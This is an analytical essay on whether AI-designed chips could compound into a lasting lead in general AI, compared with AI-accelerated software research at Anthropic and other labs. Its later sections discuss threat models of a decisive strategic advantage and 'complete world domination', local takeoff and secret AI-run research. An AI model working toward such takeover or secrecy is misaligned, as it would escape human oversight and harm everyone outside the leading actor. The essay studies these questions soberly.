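| Extra training compute | Rise in the index |
|---|---|
| 1.7% (AlphaEvolve's scheduling and kernel gains) | 0.1 points |
| 3% (a generous guess for AlphaChip) | 0.2 points |
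| 10% | 0.6 points |
| 100% | 4.5 points |

For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this formula, a one-point rise takes about 17% more training compute, far more than any layout tool has provided. The formula may also overstate the effect of compute, because it comes from comparing different models, and developers who spend more on training often have better data too.

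### Chips that suit only some jobs

The conversion is less complete for a chip built only for inference, such as Jalapeño, though it can still help with training by taking over other work. Suppose a company has 100 GPUs that can do both jobs, with 60 answering users and 40 training new models. If it buys inference chips that can do the work of 30 GPUs and moves half of its users' requests to them, it can train on 70 GPUs. Once it has moved all the requests, more inference chips won't free any more GPUs. To train models, the freed GPUs also need fast connections to one another, which machines bought for answering users may not have.

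AI research now uses a lot of inference. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An inference chip can therefore speed up work on the next model even if it isn't used for training.

Software is another obstacle. Most AI developers write their models in a framework called PyTorch, and the main open-source programs for running them were slow to support anything but Nvidia's chips. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes Google's efforts to open TPUs to outsiders. Google's earlier software translated PyTorch code into the company's own framework, which caused many problems. A newer version runs PyTorch directly, but engineers still have to write kernels specifically for TPUs. Tuning the first open model for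 it took hundreds of engineering hours.

That is a small cost for a company with a million chips and a large one for a start-up. The cost is probably falling, since OpenAI's coding agents took only two months to get three unplanned models running well on Jalapeño. Better general AI may therefore make chips more interchangeable.

Chips can also become poorly suited to the models they run. Developers can store a model's numbers in 4 bits each instead of 8, which halves the memory needed but loses some quality. Google's Ironwood chip has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. Ibarra and colleagues found that it produced up to 50% more output per dollar than Nvidia's B200 with 8-bit numbers, but that Nvidia's chips kept the lead with 4-bit numbers. Google has added 4-bit arithmetic to its next inference chip. Because new chips take years to arrive, a layout tool may optimise one for a number format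 that developers no longer prefer when it is released.

### Selling computing power to a rival

An owner with the wrong chips, or too many of them, can sell the capacity, even to a direct competitor, and spend the money on something else. Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini, has committed to more than a million TPUs. Ibarra and colleagues report that it is buying about 400,000 and renting the rest from Google's cloud, mainly for training. They expect Anthropic to use more TPUs than Google DeepMind by 2029. Any improvement AlphaChip makes to those chips will therefore help to train Claude.

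Google keeps part of the benefit. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that, at one operating point, Ironwood produces 77% more output per dollar than the B200 at Google's internal cost, and 50% more at the cost to an outside buyer. The buyer therefore pays about 17% more per chip than Google does (1.77/1.50 ≈ 1.18, or slightly less before rounding).

Google is working hard to make these sales. It has agreed to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it does not own, up from $6.5 billion the previous September (Dina, *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*, 2026). It may also buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use*, 2026).

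Anthropic buys from many other suppliers. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* lists SpaceX among them, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) describes another large deal, with AMD. The circuits that OpenAI's models improved for AMD could therefore be used to train Claude.

Some companies that have their own chips won't sell them. OpenAI's head of hardware told Axios that the company needs so much computing power that it can't imagine offering its Jalapeño chip to anyone else. While computing power is this scarce, a company with its own chip can keep the whole gain, provided it can get enough of the chips made.

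### More computing per wafer, but no more wafers

A better chip design gets more computing out of each silicon wafer, but it doesn't increase the number of wafers a factory makes. Factory capacity, advanced packaging and memory were all scarce in 2026, and how much a better design helps depends on which is scarcest.

Suppose AI makes a chip's arithmetic block 10% smaller, and the block fills half of the chip. That frees 5% of the chip's area. The designers can shrink the chip, so that each wafer holds about 5% more chips (1/0.95 ≈ 1.05). Or they can keep the chip the same size and use the freed area to fit about 11% more arithmetic units (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11).

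Suppose the company has enough wafers, memory and packaging for 100,000 of the old chips. If it shrinks the chip, it gets about 105,000, but 5,000 of them have no memory and are useless. If it fills the space instead, it gets 100,000 working chips with 11% more arithmetic each. Given enough power, the extra arithmetic would help with training and with reading prompts, but not much with writing replies.

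| What is scarce | Smaller chip | Same size, more arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 5% more chips | up to 11% more computing per chip |
| Packaging or memory chips | no more working chips | up to 11% more computing per chip |
| Speed of access to memory | 5% more chips, if there is memory for them | little gain |

The supply of chips is growing quickly for other reasons. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, 5% more chips equals about 15 days of growth.

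Chips also need data centres, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which discusses how AI might go from human level to far beyond it, predicts that physical work such as chip manufacturing will dampen any self-improvement that depends on it.

### Three loops with different speeds

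Davidson and colleagues take these physical limits into account by splitting AI progress into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and other code. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research that makes each chip better. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, doing everything from mining the raw materials to running the factories.

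| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | many months to update factories and print chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | years to build factories | 80% | 10⁵-fold |

They call these numbers very rough. Each is the chance for one loop alone, after AI has taken over *all* of the work in it, and doesn't account for obstacles such as regulation and war.

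The slowest feedback loop, in which robots build more robots and factories, is also the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories if there are enough raw materials, and any improvement in the robots increases output further. Software research is less certain to accelerate because each discovery tends to make the next one harder.

The loops can also work together. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at 75% for the software and chip technology loops combined, and at 90% for all three. If the first two loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate would be about 83%. The 75% estimate makes sense if the same things could weaken both, such as AI being worse at research than expected.

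The figures for possible growth are even more speculative. For software, they assume that the first AI as capable as a top human expert will take 10²⁹ arithmetic operations to train, while a person learns with the equivalent of about 10²⁴. Matching human efficiency would therefore be a 10⁵-fold improvement, and they guess that a further 10⁷-fold improvement might be possible. They treat a thousandfold increase in effective compute as roughly equal to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On that scale, software has room for about four such jumps and chip technology for two more.

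They expect AI to take over software research first, because AI companies have the data and can test a new program immediately. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on skills that specialists teach their apprentices, mostly at other companies. Within chip technology, design is the quickest part, because a factory can often start printing a new design right away, whereas a better ASML machine has to be built and installed first.

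Chip design would be especially important in one of their scenarios, where software rapidly improves about a thousandfold and then slows, so further progress has to wait for better chips and more factories. In another, software improves at least a millionfold, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in the other two loops.

### Would the software loop run out of computing power?

Software progress might slow down early because AI research needs experiments. Researchers test an idea by training models with it, which takes computing power. With a fixed number of chips, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

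How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace computing power, for instance by choosing better experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling. Assuming that research labour and computing power matter equally today, unlimited labour with fixed computing power could speed up research by at most

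2^(σ/(1 − σ))

| σ | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 1/2 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 5/6 | 32 times |
| 10/11 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Sceptics point to American manufacturing, where one study put σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and machinery, at about 0.7. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would speed up the research only about five times. Progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find.

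Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research than in factories. Factory studies usually cover cases where the ratio of workers to machines changed by a factor of about two, which is weak evidence about a change of a thousandfold or more. They measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter or faster. AI researchers can also test an idea on a model a thousandth of the size, which has no equivalent in factories. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips.

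A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the biggest training runs count. Forethought replies that such experiments have become rarer over the past decade, because the biggest runs grew faster than the world's supply of computing power, yet software kept improving. This is a good reply to the claim that large experiments are indispensable, but a weaker one to the claim that they are very useful, because the enormous growth in the number of researchers may have compensated for having fewer of them.

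Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ directly. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they looked at how each company's computing power per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. A 1% change in the relative price went with a 2.6% change in computing power per employee, so σ was about 2.6 and there was no ceiling.

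A second version of the analysis used the number of large experiments instead of raw computing power. Computing had become cheaper, but large experiments had become more expensive because the biggest models had grown so much. This version estimated σ at about zero, which means extra researchers would not help without more experiments.

So the same data support both sides, depending on what counts as an input. There are also only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The assumed ratio is very different from an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, in which OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development computing for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

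### Discoveries that need bigger training runs

Even if AI researchers needed few experiments, their discoveries might bring little benefit without more computing power. Epoch AI describes a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM in a small training run of 10¹⁵ operations. In a run 30 times larger, it was 26 times as efficient. Much of the apparently steady progress in software may therefore come from using a few old discoveries in ever larger runs, and that part of the progress would stop if the runs stopped growing.

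This would also explain why software kept improving while large experiments became rarer, which weakens Forethought's reply. But the evidence comes from small models and is extrapolated a long way to the size of modern ones. Better training data may not depend so much on scale. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because their companies kept making the runs larger. If computing power stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that don't need larger runs.

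The newest estimate leaves out both shortages. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models whether AI software progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In the model, this requires fast enough growth in both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of work it can do per unit of computing power. If AI could do every task but inefficiently, the chips could run too few AI researchers, and if it were very efficient but could not do some of the tasks, the research would have to wait for people to do them.

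Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and software progress kept accelerating in 49% of them. That figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not the probability of that outcome. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. In the model, a chip that can run 10% more AI researchers has the same immediate effect as a 10% gain in efficiency, so better inference chips would help where the loop is most likely to fall short.

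Despite their disagreements, the two sides make similar personal guesses about the chance of a very large explosion. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software alone would raise effective compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year, despite limits on computing power. Epoch AI's more sceptical article gives about 15% for an increase of that size in a year.

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the existing data are too unreliable to settle the question. AI companies could get better data by randomly assigning extra computing power to some research teams and extra staff to others. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative: asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

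A better chip is useful whichever side is right. Once AI does the research, 10% more computing power can run both 10% more experiments and 10% more AI researchers, so total research effort rises by about 10% whatever σ is. The two sides disagree about how much software can achieve without new chips. If it can achieve a lot, the few percent gained from a layout tool will be small compared with the gains from software. If it can't, progress in general AI will depend on the supply and quality of chips, and each improvement will take years to arrive.

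## Whether a compounding narrow lead becomes a general one

Google has a layout tool of its own, designs its own chips and trains its own models on them. A company in that position might hope to turn a lead in chip design into a lead in general AI. It would keep its tool to itself, each generation of chips would improve both the models and the tool, and eventually no rival could catch up. This argument has five premises:

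1. The narrow gain is real, meaning that the tool beats whatever the company would otherwise have used.
2. The gain feeds back strongly enough to keep growing.
3. The tool's output converts into general capability.
4. The company keeps the gain from its rivals.
5. The chip route outruns every other route to general AI.

All five have to hold. If each independently had an 80% chance of holding, the whole argument would have about a 33% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

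### From a better tool to a better model

Some narrow gains are real. Google compared AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule with the old one in its own data centres and recovered 0.7% of its computing resources. But a useful tool may be no better than the alternatives, as would be true of AlphaChip if Cadence's placer could have served Google equally well.

The evidence weakens the feedback premise more than it weakens any other premise. In its favour, returns to hardware research have been so high that a tool supplying a fifth of the research input might sustain its own growth, and general models are taking over more design work. But the estimates of *k* for chip tools, AlphaEvolve and Jalapeño range from almost zero to 0.024, and the threshold is 1. The estimates are rough, but the true value would have to be about 40 times the highest one for the premise to hold.

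A lead in chip design adds to general AI capability because faster chips help train any model, but the gain is small. A chip that is 3% faster raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.2 points.

A company could still build a lead without feedback by using an exclusive tool on every chip. If the tool made the company's chips improve 3% more than rivals' chips in each two-year generation, the lead after five generations would be 1.03⁵ ≈ 1.16, or 16%. Chip performance per dollar grows by that much in about four and a half months, so ten years of exclusive use would put the company less than half a year ahead.

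### What growth does to a lead

Suppose two companies grow along the same path, with one staying half a year behind the other. If effective compute doubles every year, the leader has 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41 times as much as the follower. After ten years, both have grown about a thousandfold, and the ratio is still 1.41.

If growth slows, the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's shrinks. Let the leader's effective compute be *A* = *t*², where *t* is the number of years since the leader started, and let the follower be six months behind. At year 2 the leader has 2² = 4 and the follower has 1.5² = 2.25, a ratio of 1.78. By year 10 they have 100 and 90.25, a ratio of 1.11.

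Accelerating growth instead increases the ratio between the leader and a follower half a year behind. Let the leader's *A* = 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is time in years and *T* is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Two years before *T*, the leader has 1/2 and the follower has 1/2.5, a ratio of 1.25. With a quarter of a year left, the leader has 1/0.25 = 4 and the follower has 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33, a ratio of 3.

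| Growth | Earlier ratio | Later ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing, *A* = *t*² | 1.78 at year 2 | 1.11 at year 10 |
| Steady, doubling yearly | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Accelerating, *A* = 1/(*T* − *t*) | 1.25 with two years left | 3 with a quarter-year left |

So compounding alone does not widen a relative lead. The leader stays half a year ahead in all three cases, but that half year covers more progress when growth is faster.

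In the research model used earlier, growth accelerates only when *k* is above 1, so a lead also widens only above that threshold. A tool with a *k* of 0.02 gives its owner a slightly larger gain, but not a widening lead.

A ratio of 3 is also a smaller advantage than it sounds. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, tripling the training compute raises a model's score by 6.5 × ln 3 ≈ 7 points, and multiplying it by 1.41 raises the score by about 2. Growth would have to keep accelerating for longer to produce a much larger ratio, and real factories may not be able to sustain that even though the formula allows it.

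Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to national economies. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same steady rate, the American economy stays eight times as large. If larger economies grow faster, the largest can end up producing nearly everything. Trade complicates this, because countries that trade grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world on its own, a country would need to start with more than half of the world's output.

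### Would rivals keep up?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the most extreme kind of lead, a decisive strategic advantage. Such a lead is, in Bostrom's words as quoted by Forethought, "sufficient to enable [its holder] to achieve complete world domination".

Bostrom thought the chance of such a lead depended on how long AI took to go from human level to far beyond it. If that took days or weeks, the first project would probably finish before the second began, whereas over decades others would have time to copy it. Rivals in past technology races usually followed within a few months or years, as when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States. One round of the chip loop takes two to four years, so a rival following with the usual delay would catch up within a round or two.

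Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued about the same question on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff, in which one project's AI improves itself so quickly that it leaves the rest of the world behind, perhaps within weeks or even hours. A small difference between projects could then become a very large one. If one project has a *k* of 1.01 and another 0.99, the first project's gains are about seven times as large after a hundred rounds. A hundred rounds take about three months if each takes a day, but three centuries if each needs a new generation of chips. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore much more plausible for software than for chips.

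Hanson replied that progress comes from many innovations, most of them small, and that their inventors sell them, publish them or lose them to imitators. Farming and industry sped up economic growth enormously, and both spread far beyond where they began. Hanson also expected AI projects to buy most of what they needed from one another.

Chip design seems much closer to Hanson's picture. AlphaEvolve's gains were about 1% each, and open-source programs soon imitated it. EDA vendors sell the same tools to competing chipmakers. But sharing does not rule out a large temporary lead. Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise during an AI transition could raise the US share from a quarter to about 70%.

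Forethought considers the spread of technology the best objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, even the published graph of its performance made similar systems easier to reproduce. Rivals can train on the answers of any model they can pay to use and take apart any chip they can buy. A government could try to block this copying, but its own companies would lose sales.

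In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a reader argues that secrecy would become much easier once AIs did all the research. No human researcher would know the important secrets, so a rival would have nobody to bribe or hire. The reader thinks that even a small nation could then outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, provided nobody attacked or embargoed it. This is the best argument for the secrecy premise, but it applies only if AI already does the research, which a chip-design tool doesn't do. Keeping research secret in this way also wouldn't stop a customer from taking apart a chip.

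Copying shortens the follower's delay. If the delay falls from six months to three, the leader's ratio falls from 1.41 to 1.19 under steady growth, and from 3 to 2 under accelerating growth with a quarter-year left. So a leader whose growth is accelerating can have a larger lead over a fast copier (2) than a steadily growing leader has over a slow one (1.41).

For chips, Davidson and colleagues expect power to spread along the supply chain. Whoever owned the AI chips and algorithms would directly control an explosion driven by chip technology, but suppliers would have indirect power because they could hold up the next round. Each extra physical step gives more people a chance to refuse, bargain or copy. If robots also had to build the factories, mines and power stations, countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, would probably become important too.

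### Intel and ASML

Intel's manufacturing lead looked as if it should compound. For decades it had the best factories in the industry. Its profits paid for the next manufacturing process, and its processors ran much of the software engineers used to design new chips. In 2012 Intel began selling processors with FinFETs, transistors that stand up from the silicon like a fin and leak less current. TSMC began mass-producing them about three years later.

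Intel then lost a lead that had taken decades to build, through a single engineering failure. Its 10-nanometre process, originally due in 2016, reached volume production only in 2019. TSMC had started mass-producing chips on a comparable process in 2018.

Faster processors help engineers design better chips, but this feedback could not protect Intel's lead because Intel sold its processors to everyone. Engineers designing chips for TSMC's factories could run their design software on the same Intel machines. TSMC also made chips for many companies, including Apple, and the huge demand for phones gave it money and manufacturing experience that Intel lacked.

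ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, has kept its lead. It is the only company that sells machines for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. These machines make their light by hitting tiny drops of molten tin with a laser tens of thousands of times a second, and focus it with extremely smooth mirrors. ASML and its partners spent around two decades developing the machines. Nikon and Canon, which competed with ASML in older kinds of lithography, never brought an EUV machine to market.

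This monopoly has made ASML rich without making it a leader in AI. ASML doesn't make processors or train large models. Its customers use its machines to make the chips that supply computing power. Intel, TSMC and Samsung all invested in ASML in 2012 to help develop EUV. Intel invested the most, but TSMC used EUV in production about four years before Intel did. ASML also depends on the German company Zeiss to make its mirrors and on an American subsidiary to develop its light source, and the Dutch government has not allowed EUV sales to China.

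ASML could gain real power by threatening to stop selling. Forethought points out that a country cut off from trade could not make more advanced chips until it had rediscovered everything ASML has learned. But ASML would lose its income if it carried out the threat, and governments would probably intervene. An EUV machine also does little to help design a better one, so the monopoly comes from accumulated skill rather than a feedback loop.

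Intel's lead failed because the assumption of secrecy did not hold. ASML's lead lasted, but only other companies used its machines to develop general AI. Two companies are a small sample, and neither owned every stage from chipmaking machines to AI models. Google comes much closer, so it is a better test, but it has chosen to sell and rent its chips to Anthropic, a direct rival in general AI.

### The faster route through software

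AI can also speed up AI research directly, by writing code, running experiments and helping to choose the next ones. Each round of this loop takes about three months and requires no new chip.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining this process at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR had internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

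The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that public models alone could suggest a single jump with no other change of pace. AI still mostly assists, and according to Globaia, METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

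Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details were confidential and could help competitors move faster. The removal makes the finding harder to trust, but it also suggests that Anthropic thinks its research lead is worth protecting and that rivals could copy it from a description.

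In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic divided its research into hundreds of kinds of task and rated how much of each its model Claude did. By August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude "leads" a task when it does most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. It at least collaborated on over 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. Claude also produced the ratings, so they may be biased.

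AI has taken over research judgement more slowly than coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, an internal test compared Claude's judgement about the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research. Claude matched the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

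These figures allow a rough comparison with the chip loop. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software research has an *r* of about 1.2 for thinking alone, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If Claude's share of the thinking, *s*, is 0.26, then

*k* = *s* × *r* = 0.26 × 1.2 ≈ 0.31

with a range from 0.1 to 0.94. This counts only the work Claude leads, and it ignores the computing power that experiments need. Even so, it is about 13 times the 0.024 estimated for Jalapeño, and the rounds are much shorter. Chip research has the higher returns, with an *r* of about 3 for thinking, but AI does far less of it.

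Doubling the overall pace also takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that software is only one source of progress, so it must improve two to three times as fast. Improving software takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments stays the same, nine times the labour makes software progress only √9 = 3 times as fast. The required speed-up in labour is therefore about four to nine times, or perhaps ten once the easier discoveries have been made. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

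Self-reports like these are weak evidence, and other estimates of the required speed-up differ. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is also sceptical of self-reports, and guesses that a fivefold speed-up in labour would be enough. It interprets an earlier statement by Anthropic as implying that the speed-up would need to be about fortyfold.

A better chip adds little compared with a doubling in the pace of software progress. At the low end of Epoch AI's estimate, software improvements halve the computing needed for a given capability every year. A company that doubles that pace gains an extra factor of two in efficiency each year over a rival that doesn't. An exclusive chip that is 10% better would match only about 50 days of that advantage (365 × ln 1.1 / ln 2 ≈ 50), and it would arrive years later.

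The software speed-up widens a lead more if competitors don't share it. Suppose two companies are half a year apart, with effective compute that doubles yearly, and the leader starts doubling every six months. If the follower makes the same change half a year later, the ratio of their effective compute rises from 1.41 to 2 and stays there. If the follower never does, the ratio reaches 2.8 after one year and 5.7 after two. Between companies that share their methods, the lead would keep widening only if growth kept accelerating. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures, but the data aren't enough to determine the rate of growth.

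Software leads also leak more easily than chip leads, which is the best argument for the chip route. A rival can use a stolen algorithm the same week but needs a factory to use a stolen chip design. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American AI companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. A lead in chips could outlast several leads in software if software progress slowed.

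Davidson and colleagues expect the advantage in a software explosion to go to whoever starts with the most AI chips and the best algorithms. But those chips must already be installed, and their owner need not have designed them. Anthropic has sped up its research while relying heavily on other companies' chips, including ones AlphaChip helped lay out.

Timing is the largest problem for a company starting now. All the forecasters in Lifland and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, a company will probably have an AI in 2027 that is worth more to its research than the best human team. The forecast could easily be wrong, because it relies heavily on METR's estimate, and the forecasters' own model had given a speed-up of this size less than a 4% chance three months earlier. But a chip project begun in December 2026 would not normally lead to a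 newly trained model until the end of 2028 at the earliest, and possibly not until 2030. Even if the forecast is a year too early, AI would be doing most software research before any model had been trained on the new chip.
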